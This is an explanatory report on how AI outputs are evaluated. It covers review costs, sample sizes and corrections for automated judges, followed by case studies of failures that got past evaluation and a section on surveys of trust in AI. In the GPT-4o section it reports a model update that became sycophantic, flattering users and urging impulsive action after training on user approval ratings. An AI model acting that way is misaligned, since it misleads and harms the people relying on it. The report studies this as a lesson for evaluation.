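Both projects' costs fit the rough figures in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, which puts reviewing 1,000 outputs at $1,000 or more for humans and $10 to $50 for an automated judge. Trivago's crowd workers cost even less, about 80p per review, but most failed the attention checks.

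Specialists can cost far more. Companies such as Mercor recruit professionals to help AI developers train and grade models. Mercor claimed an average rate of $86 an hour and paid out about $2 million a day, according to Angelo's Fortune article *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills.'* (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that by August it was paying more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting on recruiters' advertisements in October, and Mercor lists some current rates on its website.

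| Reviewer | Advertised pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Emergency physician | $100 to $200 | Mercor |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Finance expert | Up to $150 | Angelo |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Specialist in pay, benefits and job analysis | $65 to $115 | Mercor |
| Bilingual expert | From $10 | Angelo |

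These are advertised rates, mostly for work that improves models, and a company that hires through a recruiter will presumably also pay a fee. They are still a useful guide to the cost of a professional's time.

Suppose the insurer's reviewers cost $60 an hour and spend six minutes on each summary. One review costs $6, and two cost $12. Reviewing each of the original 200 summaries twice took 40 hours and cost $2,400. Six minutes is realistic only if a typical call lasts about five minutes. For a forty-minute call, two reviews would cost more than $80.

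### What 200 summaries can establish

The insurer's reviewers and claims manager found 175 of the 200 summaries acceptable, or 87.5%. Another random 200 would probably have given a slightly different figure. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the insurer, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.875 × 0.125 / 200), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 92%. If release requires a rate of 90%, the sample can't show whether the assistant meets it.

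The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many summaries. A margin of two points requires about 1,050 summaries and $12,600, and a margin of one point requires about 4,200 summaries and $50,000. The margin accounts only for chance in which calls were sampled. If both reviewers missed the same six bad summaries, the sample's real acceptance rate is 84.5%, and they would make the same kind of mistake in a larger sample.

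Comparing two versions takes even more reviewing, because both results are uncertain. Suppose a new version raises the true rate from 87.5% to 90.5%. The insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting that rise, which statisticians call 80% power, and it accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when none exists. If each version summarises a separate random sample of calls, the number of summaries per version is approximately

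*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.875 and *p*₂ = 0.905, the answer is about 1,700 summaries per version, or 3,400 in total. If two reviewers each spent six minutes on every summary, the review would take 680 hours and cost about $41,000. At Mercor's claimed average of $86 an hour, it would cost about $58,000.

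Whether the test is worth its cost depends on how much the insurer uses the assistant. At 100,000 calls a year, a three-point rise in the share of acceptable summaries means 3,000 fewer unacceptable ones. An insurer with 2,000 calls a year would avoid only 60, and it wouldn't have enough calls for the test.

Small samples are enough to detect large changes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends a fixed set of 50 to 200 cases that a team can rerun after every change. In its experiment, adding generic rules to a prompt cut one model's passes on a document question-answering test from 26 out of 30 to 9 out of 30, a drop large enough to detect without reviewing 1,700 cases. But if the insurer reviewed separate samples of 200 summaries per version, a fall would have to be about 11 points or more for the insurer to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A team that finds "no significant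 difference" in such a test may have reviewed too few outputs to detect one.

### Rare harm and the rule of three

Some failures matter even if they are very rare, such as a summary that promises a payment the policy doesn't cover. Reviewers who find no such promise in *n* random summaries still need to know how high the true rate could be.

If the rate is *p*, the chance that one summary is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

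(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, if 3,000 reviews find no false promises, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.1%. At 100,000 calls a year, that still allows up to 100 false promises a year. A single false promise among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%. Using two reviewers for the 3,000 reviews would cost $36,000.

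The same rule applies to a modest criterion such as fewer than one serious error per 100 summaries. The insurer would need to review about 300 summaries and find no serious errors to be confident of meeting it. A sample of 200 with no serious errors is too small, because the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

The rule also holds only if reviewers notice every failure. If a reviewer catches only 56% of false promises, the limit after finding none in 3,000 summaries is 3 / (3,000 × 0.56), or about 0.18%. Random review is therefore an expensive way to check for very rare harm. The insurer could learn more by writing 100 test calls in which customers push for a promise of payment. Those tests could show what triggers the failure, though not how often it happens in ordinary use.

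### Scoring both versions on the same calls

The figure of 1,700 summaries per version assumes that each version summarises a separate sample of calls. If both versions summarise the same calls, differences in difficulty between calls largely cancel out. A short, clear call will usually produce two good summaries, which are little help in judging which version is better. The comparison depends on the calls where one version passes and the other fails.

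Suppose the new version alone passes on 6% of calls and the old one alone passes on 3%. The difference is again three points, but the insurer now needs about 780 calls to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The reviewers also need to listen to each call only once. If the second summary adds two minutes per call, two reviewers can finish in about 208 hours for $12,500, less than a third of the original cost.

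The saving depends on how often the versions differ. If their errors were unrelated, they would differ on about 20% of calls, and the insurer would again need roughly 1,700 calls, although it would still save listening time. The assistant's outputs also vary from run to run, so even two runs of the same version would differ on some calls. A pilot of 100 calls would show roughly how often the versions differ before the insurer commits to the full test.

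### Sampling by risk

Most of the review budget for a random sample goes to ordinary calls. If 10% of calls involve an injury, a random sample of 200 would include about 20 of them, too few to measure how well the assistant handles injuries. The insurer could instead review 100 injury calls and 100 others, choosing at random within each group.

If 35 of the injury summaries and 10 of the others are unacceptable, the raw failure rate is 45 out of 200, or 22.5%. That figure is too high for ordinary use because injury calls make up half of the sample. Weighting each group by its real share gives

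0.10 × 35% + 0.90 × 10% = 12.5%

The margin for injury calls shrinks from about 21 points to about nine. But the margin for the overall rate grows from 4.6 points to 5.4, because the insurer reviewed fewer of the calls that make up 90% of its business. Sampling by risk is a good choice if a mistake about an injury does much more harm than other mistakes.

The insurer could sort the calls by searching the transcripts for words such as "hurt" or "ambulance". Some injury calls would end up in the wrong group, especially if the transcription is poor. These errors don't bias the overall estimate as long as every call belongs to one group and the weights match the groups' actual sizes. But the 35% would then describe calls with those words rather than all injury calls.

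### Reviewing some outputs twice

Two reviewers catch more errors than one, but they don't both have to read every output. Badawi and colleagues collected 4,924 judgements on 4,100 replies in their main phase, so at least 79% of the replies had only one reviewer. They checked consistency separately by having all the reviewers score a shared set.

In the insurer's test of 3,400 summaries, the first reviewer could read all of them. If she rejected 12.5%, as before, a second reviewer would read those 425 rejections and a random fifth (595) of the 2,975 acceptances. The work would fall from 680 hours to 442, and the cost from about $41,000 to $26,500.

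The random fifth shows roughly how many bad summaries the first reviewer missed. If the second reviewer finds 24 bad summaries among the 595, about 120 of the 2,975 are probably bad. The insurer can correct its total, though the result is less certain than if two people had read every summary. A team that double-checks only the rejections will remove false alarms but not find the missed errors, so it will overestimate the quality of its product.

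The insurer could also use its original 40 hours to have one person read 400 summaries instead of having two people read 200. The margin of error would fall from 4.6 points to 3.2. However, the insurer wouldn't know how many errors that reviewer missed, and in the original sample each reviewer missed at least seven of 25.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Some companies already use a judge to decide which outputs an expert should read. If the insurer's judge marks 100 of 1,000 summaries as doubtful, and one handler reads those plus 90 chosen at random from the other 900, the review takes 19 hours and costs $1,140. Reading all 1,000 would take 100 hours and cost $6,000.

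The same reviews can give an overall error rate if the insurer weights them correctly. Suppose 40 of the 100 doubtful summaries are wrong, and three of the 90 chosen at random. Each of the 90 represents ten summaries, so the estimate is 40 + 30 = 70 errors in 1,000, or 7%. Dividing the 43 errors by the 190 summaries reviewed would give a misleading 23%.

How much money the judge saves here depends on whether it is less confident when it is wrong. If it is just as confident in its mistakes as in its correct verdicts, reviewing its low-confidence verdicts will catch no more mistakes than reviewing a random sample of the same size.

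### Correcting a judge's pass rate

An automated judge can read every summary for very little money, but its pass rate is wrong in a predictable way. The insurer's judge passes 96% of acceptable summaries and catches 52% of unacceptable ones, so it passes the other 48%. If the true share of acceptable summaries is θ, the judge's pass rate should be

pass rate = 0.96 × θ + 0.48 × (1 − θ)

Suppose the judge reads 10,000 new summaries and passes 90%. Solving the equation for θ gives

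θ = (0.90 + 0.52 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.52 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.48 = 0.875

The corrected estimate is 87.5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for automated judges. In the general formula, the numerator is the judge's pass rate plus its catch rate minus 1, and the denominator is the share of good outputs it passes plus its catch rate minus 1.

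The denominator measures how well the judge separates good summaries from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad summaries equally often, in which case no correction is possible. The insurer's judge has a denominator of 0.48, and dividing by 0.48 roughly doubles any error in the numerator.

The catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 70%. The corrected estimate would be 80% at the low end and 91% at the high end. Allowing for the uncertainty in all three rates, the margin of error is about 7.5 points, wider than the 4.6 points the insurer gets from the 200 human labels alone, even though the judge evaluated 10,000 summaries.

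*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for error rates being estimated, and a way to allocate human labels that shortens the interval. The insurer's priority would be to find more unacceptable summaries, since 25 is too few to measure the catch rate well.

The correction works much better with a stronger judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so the denominator was 0.871 + 0.968 − 1, or about 0.84. The researchers then applied the correction to the model's verdicts on the full set of 65,704 pairs. To calculate the margin, they repeated the estimate 10,000 times,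 randomly varying the sample of papers and the model's error rates. They acknowledge that the method assumes those error rates are the same across all the pairs.

When a judge passes almost every output, the formula can give an impossible result. If the insurer's judge passed 98% of summaries, the formula would put the true rate at 104%. Even a perfect assistant should have a pass rate of only 96%, because the judge wrongly rejects 4% of good summaries. So either the judge's error rates have changed or the original estimates were off.

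*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a case of this kind with AI agents that carry out customers' transactions. The judge detected only about one in five of the failure patterns in the study, and it reported no failures in one batch. The correction can't turn a report of zero into a useful estimate, and only independent human labels could show how many failures there were. For batches with some reported failures, the paper suggests that the true number might be three to six times higher, but it calls this an illustration. The study measured the share of failure patterns the judge detected, but the formula needs the share of individual failing turns it caught. The insurer would make the same mistake if it measured the share of wrong dates its judge catches and used that as the share of bad summaries it catches.

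### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another way to combine human and automated labels in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. The insurer starts with the judge's average on a large sample, then adjusts it by the average difference between people and the judge on a smaller sample that both have labelled:

estimate = judge's average on 10,000 summaries + average of (human label − judge's label) on 200 summaries

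An acceptable output counts as 1 and an unacceptable one as 0. The judge passed 90% of the 10,000 outputs. On the 200 outputs that people reviewed, they accepted 87.5% and the judge passed 90%, so the judge's rate was 2.5 points higher than the human rate. Subtracting that difference from the judge's 90% on the 10,000 gives an estimate of 87.5%.

The 200 human labels already give the insurer that figure, and the judge is used to reduce its margin of error. The judge's average on 10,000 summaries is very precise, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the difference between the judge's labels and people's labels on the 200. If the judge rarely disagreed with people, that difference would vary little and the margin would be small. But this judge disagreed on 19 of the 200, so the margin falls only from 4.6 points to about 4.3.

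A later version, called PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets. It starts from the human average and adds a fraction of the gap between the judge's averages on the large and small samples:

estimate = human average on 200 + λ × (judge's average on 10,000 − judge's average on 200)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.57, which reduces the margin to 3.9 points.

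To get a margin of 3.9 points from human review alone, the insurer would have to review about 275 summaries instead of 200, so the tuned method saves about 75 double reviews, worth $900. Running the judge on 10,000 summaries costs $100 to $500, at $10 to $50 per 1,000 outputs. The insurer saves money, but not much, and without tuning it saves only about $330. Running the judge on a million summaries would still leave the margin at about 3.9 points.

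A better judge would help much more. If it caught 90% of bad summaries and passed 98% of good ones, the tuned margin would be about 2.4 points. People alone would have to review about 750 summaries to match that. The insurer should therefore try to improve the judge before paying to run it on more outputs.

Another option is to use a weak judge only where it is likely to be right. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested this on about 55,000 comparisons in which people had chosen between two chatbots' answers. GPT-5.2 made the same choice as people 68% of the time. The researchers trained a classifier to predict when the model would agree with people, and used it to filter the model's labels before estimating how often each chatbot won. If the insurer found that its judge was reliable on short calls but not long ones, it could leave the long ones out of its automated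 labels, as long as people still reviewed a random sample of all calls.

### When the calls change

Prediction-powered inference needs the 200 human-labelled summaries to be a random sample from the same kind of calls as the 10,000. The error-rate correction can use labels from an earlier period, even if the assistant was better or worse then, as long as the judge still passes the same share of good summaries and rejects the same share of bad ones.

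Suppose a storm brings in hundreds of claims over bad phone lines, and the true share of acceptable summaries falls from 87.5% to 75%. The insurer runs its judge on the new summaries but relies on its old human labels. The accuracy of its estimate depends on whether the judge's error rate has changed too. In the last row below, bad transcripts hide so many errors that the judge's catch rate drops from 52% to 30%.

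| Situation | True rate | Judge's pass rate | Error-rate correction | Prediction-powered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original calls | 87.5% | 90% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| More bad summaries, judge as reliable as before | 75% | 84% | 75% | 81.5% |
| More bad summaries, judge misses more of them | 75% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 87% |

In the second situation, the error-rate correction is correct, while the untuned prediction-powered estimate is 6.5 points too high. In the third, both methods give reassuring figures that are more than 11 points too high, and the judge's own pass rate has barely changed. A margin of error calculated from the old labels would not reveal the problem.

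The way the insurer chooses summaries for review can also invalidate the calculation. If reviewers find several errors in calls about floods and then focus on those calls, their labels no longer come from a simple random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of these methods to AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. The paper develops a version for ranking models when people's previous choices influence which pair they compare next. A product team can avoid this problem by setting aside a random sample for measurement and letting reviewers look for errors wherever they suspect them in the remaining summaries.

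After the storm, the insurer can best protect itself by having people review a new random sample of calls. Two reviewers could check 100 summaries for $1,200. If the true rate had fallen to 75%, there would be about a 90% chance of a result low enough to rule out the usual 87.5%.

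## Which failures got past evaluation, and would better human review have caught them?

A company can test a product extensively and still release a faulty one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

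### OpenAI's testers had doubts

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the company's usual checks before a release. The company tests a model with questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests cover malicious users and sensitive topics such as suicide. Experienced staff also spend a long time talking to the model, a step that OpenAI, like many companies, calls a vibe check. Finally, a small number of users try the new version in an A/B test, and the company looks at their ratings, preferences and usage.

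OpenAI's update generally did well on the test questions, and the users in the trial liked it. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and released it because users had responded well.

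OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. After watching usage and feedback for two days, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The user trial was a poor test for sycophancy. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model, and people sometimes reward a reply for agreeing with them. The trial measured much the same kind of approval, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in it. OpenAI had also tested the update's changes separately. Each had looked beneficial, but the company suspects that together they caused the sycophancy.

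Human reviewers did notice something wrong in this case, but nobody measured it. Testers could have written 100 messages in which a user announces a reckless plan or a false belief, then compared the old and new versions' replies without knowing which was which. If two reviewers had each judged every pair, at three minutes per pair, the work would have taken ten hours in total and cost $600 at the insurer's rate of $60 an hour. If the new version had encouraged the user in 40 replies and the old one in 15, OpenAI could have weighed that difference against the trial results.

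That test is easier to think of in hindsight. "Slightly off" could have meant many things, and some testers were thinking mainly about tone and style. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers' doubts turn out to be groundless, and a company that stopped for every doubt might release very little. But in this case, an informal check picked up a serious fault that the formal tests missed.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the user trial looked good.

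### Apple's false headlines

Apple had a much more formal human review behind its notification summaries, which shorten the alerts on an iPhone's screen. In December 2024 some BBC readers received a summary falsely saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the broadcaster complained that month and that Apple promised in January to make the role of AI clearer. Journalists and others also reported false summaries of headlines from Sky News, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Apple then switched the feature off for all news and entertainment apps. The BBC was reporting on its own complaint, but Apple confirmed the suspension.

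Apple had published an evaluation of these summaries in July 2024, in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. The graders were full-time employees with degrees in writing-related subjects, who had to pass training and maintain a high standard of grading. They compared each summary with the original text and marked it good, neutral or poor on five qualities, including factual accuracy to the original. A summary counted as good only if it was good on all five, and a single poor mark could make it poor overall. About 75% of the notification summaries were good and 10% were poor. The sample size was 750 for each type of summary (Apple, 2024), so about 75 notification summaries were poor.

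The published results don't show whether a poor mark meant bad grammar, a missing detail or an invented fact, and they give no separate figure for news alerts. If 50 of the 750 summaries were of news, and one news summary in 50 was false, there would be about a 36% chance that the sample contained no false headlines. The rest of Apple's testing isn't public, and the model may have changed before release. So we can't tell whether the graders never saw a false headline, or whether Apple knew of some and accepted the risk.

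A reviewer with no special expertise would have rejected the Mangione alert immediately after comparing it with the BBC's story. The review needed enough news alerts in the sample and a stricter criterion for them. News needs the stricter criterion because a false headline appears beside a news organisation's logo and many people read only the headline, whereas someone who receives a garbled summary of a friend's message will probably open the message and notice the error. Apple's main published finding, that its model produced better summaries than three comparable models, doesn't establish that one poor summary in ten is acceptable for news.

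### Deloitte's invented sources

A report by the consultancy Deloitte had a fault that almost any reader could have found by looking up the footnotes. In December 2024 the Australian government commissioned the firm to review the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules for penalising jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their welfare payments. Deloitte delivered the final report in July 2025. The following month, a journalist passed on a welfare academic's complaint about its sources.

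Letters released by the employment department, DEWR, describe the citation errors. The report cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and she confirmed that neither existed. An article attributed to another scholar also appeared not to exist. A third scholar's article was real, but the report gave it the wrong title and cited it to support a point about system design, when the article argued against imposing excessive conditions on welfare. Paoli (2025), in *Fortune*, adds that the report included a fabricated quotation from a court judgment.

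Deloitte told the government that staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to AI only for analysing computer code. It asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of A$97,587, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of the full price, which Paoli puts at $290,000. A review under Deloitte's chief risk officer corrected the citations and the case summary. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected.

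How anyone had evaluated the AI tool isn't public. But the missing step was approving the particular document before it went to the client, which Baum and Laux would call a gate. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This is the clearest case in which ordinary human review would have caught the failure. A junior employee could have checked a library catalogue and found that the books didn't exist. The misused article would have taken longer to catch, because someone would have had to read it and understand the argument.

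The errors also show why reviewers have to open every source. A made-up citation has an author, a title, a publisher and page numbers, just like a real one, so asking reviewers whether a text looks right isn't enough.

### Journalists examine AI assistants

Individual complaints exposed the faults in Apple's summaries and Deloitte's report, but public broadcasters have also tested AI products systematically. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 member broadcasters, including the BBC, put the same 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists, working in 18 countries and 14 languages, evaluated 2,709 answers.

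They judged each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. For each criterion, they rated the answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Significant sourcing issues were the most common (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

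| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini pulled the average up a good deal. The other three assistants together had significant issues in about 34% of their answers.

Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini based much of its answer on a comedy segment from the station and presented the jokes as fact. It linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of this information. A reviewer who read the answer without following the link would have noticed the odd tone but not the false source.

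The results depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant issues, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. A company that tested its assistant mostly on settled facts would get a reassuring result and learn little about how the assistant handles breaking news.

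The 45% figure also depends on what journalists in 22 organisations considered "significant". If answers with only "some issues" are included, the share rises to 81%. Every question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users wouldn't do, and this may have affected the sourcing results. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, because they want more control over how assistants use their journalism. These limitations make 45% a doubtful estimate of how often an ordinary user gets a bad answer, although a link to the wrong video is still an error.

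An earlier BBC study allows a limited comparison: among answers that the BBC assessed, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. Over roughly the same period, the share of questions that assistants refused fell from 3% in the first BBC round to 0.5% in the larger study. Companies could probably reduce errors by having assistants decline more questions about fast-moving events, though users might find the assistants less useful.

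When the results came out, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the same figures in July 2026. The assistants have changed a great deal since mid-2025, so the figures show how they performed then.

Journalists found these faults by reading answers and checking sources, so a company's own reviewers could have found them the same way. But the study tested the products from outside, so it can't show whether the companies' reviewers missed the faults or found them and decided the assistants were good enough anyway.

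Chatbots did better in a test that NPR, a US public broadcaster, ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. A chatbot that recognises propaganda may still give the wrong death toll for an earthquake, so a company can't use good results on one kind of question as evidence about the other.

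### Good answers, bad results

A careful reader could have found the faults in the news answers, but failures in medical advice can be much harder to see. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues found that language models that had answered health questions well in tests did much worse when real people asked the questions. Neither written scenarios nor a model playing the patient had exposed the problem. Reiter cites the study as a good example of impact evaluation, which measures what changes when people use a system.

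Suppose a participant in such a study is acting out a scenario in which chest pain spreads to the left arm. She tells the chatbot that she has heartburn after a big meal and forgets to mention her arm. The chatbot suggests an antacid. A doctor who reviews the conversation might mark the reply as accurate, clear and helpful, because it's a sensible answer to what she typed. Only somebody who knows the scenario can tell that the reply discouraged her from calling an ambulance when she needed one.

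Neither more reviewers nor better agreement between them would solve this problem. A stricter rubric might help a little, such as one requiring the chatbot to ask about other symptoms before it suggests a cause. But to write that rule, the company would have to know that people leave out important symptoms, which it would learn by watching them use the product. It could then score what each person decides to do, as the Babytalk researchers did with doctors' treatment decisions.

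In this study, simulated patients would have given the company false reassurance, because a simulated patient who reports every symptom in order hardly tests whether the chatbot can cope with one who doesn't. This matters because a language model can play thousands of patients overnight for very little money, which makes simulation tempting to companies. They could make simulated patients vaguer, but they would still need real conversations to check whether the vagueness was realistic.

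Even this study differed from ordinary use, because the participants worked from scenarios. Reiter would ideally test systems with patients asking about their own health problems. People who are actually ill might describe their symptoms more carefully, or be too frightened to describe them well. Newer models may be better at asking follow-up questions, so the gap could be smaller now.

The insurer faces a milder version of the same risk. Its reviewers could correctly accept a summary that mentions the customer's injury in the last sentence. A busy handler might then read only the first two sentences and never open an injury claim, so the customer would lose out.

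### Sorting the failures

What a company should change depends on why a failure reached its users. Three of the five failures can be sorted by cause with some confidence.

| Cause | Case | Reason for placing it there |
|---|---|---|
| No adequate review | Deloitte's report | Deloitte admitted that staff had not followed its review process |
| Review ignored | GPT-4o update | Expert testers had doubts, and OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial |
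| Fault that output review could not show | Medical chatbots in the study by Bean and colleagues | Models did well on the scenarios alone and much worse with real people |
| Unknown | Apple's alerts, assistants' answers about news | Outsiders found the faults in the outputs, but the companies' own testing for them isn't public |

GPT-4o is partly a borderline case, because a single flattering reply can seem friendly and the harm may appear only after someone has relied on such replies for weeks. Reviewers who rated replies one at a time might have passed most of them. But the testers' unease suggests that people could notice the change by talking to the model. The stronger explanation is therefore that OpenAI had a warning and released the update anyway.

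These failures have different remedies. Deloitte needed someone to check the sources. OpenAI needed a rule for what to do when experienced testers and user ratings disagree, ideally written before the results came in. More reviewers would have made little difference at OpenAI unless the company was also prepared to act on their findings. A company that offers medical advice needs to study its users as well as its outputs.

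In five of the six cases, a person who read the outputs with the right source or question in mind could have found the fault, which is a good argument for better human review. However, journalists and academics mostly discover faults they can see in a text. When a chatbot gives a sensible answer to a badly described symptom, the text contains no false headline or invented book for anyone to complain about. Such failures are probably more common than their share of the known cases suggests.

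## Has trust in deployed systems fallen, and is weak evaluation the reason?

Some surveys report falling trust in AI products, as one might expect when people run into faulty summaries or invented sources, but the surveys use "trust" to mean several different things. Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust, and reliance is whether people actually act on its output. A claims handler who doubts the insurer's AI summaries may still act on them because she has no time to replay the calls, while a colleague who calls the assistant excellent may still replay every call.

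A survey's results also depend on whose trust it measures, because trust can fall in one group and rise in another. At the insurer, managers approve the release, handlers work with the summaries, and customers are affected by the summaries but never see them. Managers can base their trust on test results and handlers can base theirs on experience, but customers must rely mostly on the insurer's reputation.

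### Software developers

The most detailed yearly figures come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its 2025 user survey received 49,009 responses between 29 May and 23 June. *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, published by The Decoder, reports that 33% trusted the accuracy of AI output, down from 43% in 2024. Stack Overflow also published figures of 29% for 2025 and 40% for 2024, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). In both pairs of figures, trust fell by about ten points in a year.

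Part of that fall may come from a change in the questionnaire. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) says that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral answer, which drew some people away from the other answers. A neutral answer would mostly attract people with mild opinions, and the responses of people learning to code fit this explanation. The share who trusted AI output "somewhat" fell from 44.9% to 31.3%, but the share who trusted it highly rose from 4.2% to 6.1%.

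Offering a neutral answer can't explain everything, though. On a separate question about attitudes to AI tools, favourable views among all respondents fell from 72.0% to 59.7%, and unfavourable views rose from 6.4% to 20.4%. A neutral option shouldn't make more people choose a negative one. Over the same year, the share using AI tools rose from 62% to 79%.

The apparent sharp recovery in trust in 2026 came after Stack Overflow replaced the answers that respondents could choose from. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of respondents have some trust in AI output, up from 31% the year before (a third version of the 2025 figure).

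| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who trusts AI output under any of the listed conditions. A developer who trusts it only when she can easily check it might well have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025. Counting only people who trust AI for many tasks gives 23%, which would suggest that trust fell further instead of recovering. Neither comparison is sound, so the survey can't show whether developers' trust rose or fell between 2025 and 2026.

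The wording of the question about attitudes changed less, although "favourable" became "somewhat favourable". Opinion became a little more divided, as favourable views rose from 59.7% to 62.0% and unfavourable views from 20.4% to 21.5%. Favourable views were still well below their 2024 level.

These samples are also not random. Our World in Data, a statistics website, notes that frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents say they visit the site less for simple questions. Developers who now ask an AI instead may be less likely to see the survey, so it may increasingly miss the people who rely on AI most. The number of responses fell from about 49,000 to about 31,000.

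### The general public

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) worked with the consultancy KPMG on the largest international study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveying more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 66% of people used AI with some regularity and 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

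People had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it since the researchers' earlier study, which covered 17 countries and was run before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. This is the best evidence of a decline among the public, but it compares just two points in time, and the meaning of "AI" probably changed between them. Someone asked about AI in early 2022 may have pictured film recommendations or face recognition, while someone asked in 2025 probably pictured a chatbot. The fall could therefore reflect opinions of a new product as well as lost trust in an old one.

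American polls give a mixed picture. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then hardly changed, at 50% in June 2025. These figures don't necessarily show distrust, since people can worry about a system because they expect it to work well. Gallup and Bentley University asked more directly about trust, and found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025.

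### Managers who approve releases

In autumn 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat published the results of asking companies that use AI agents whether they let the agents change live software based on automated tests alone, without human approval. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share that either allowed this or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

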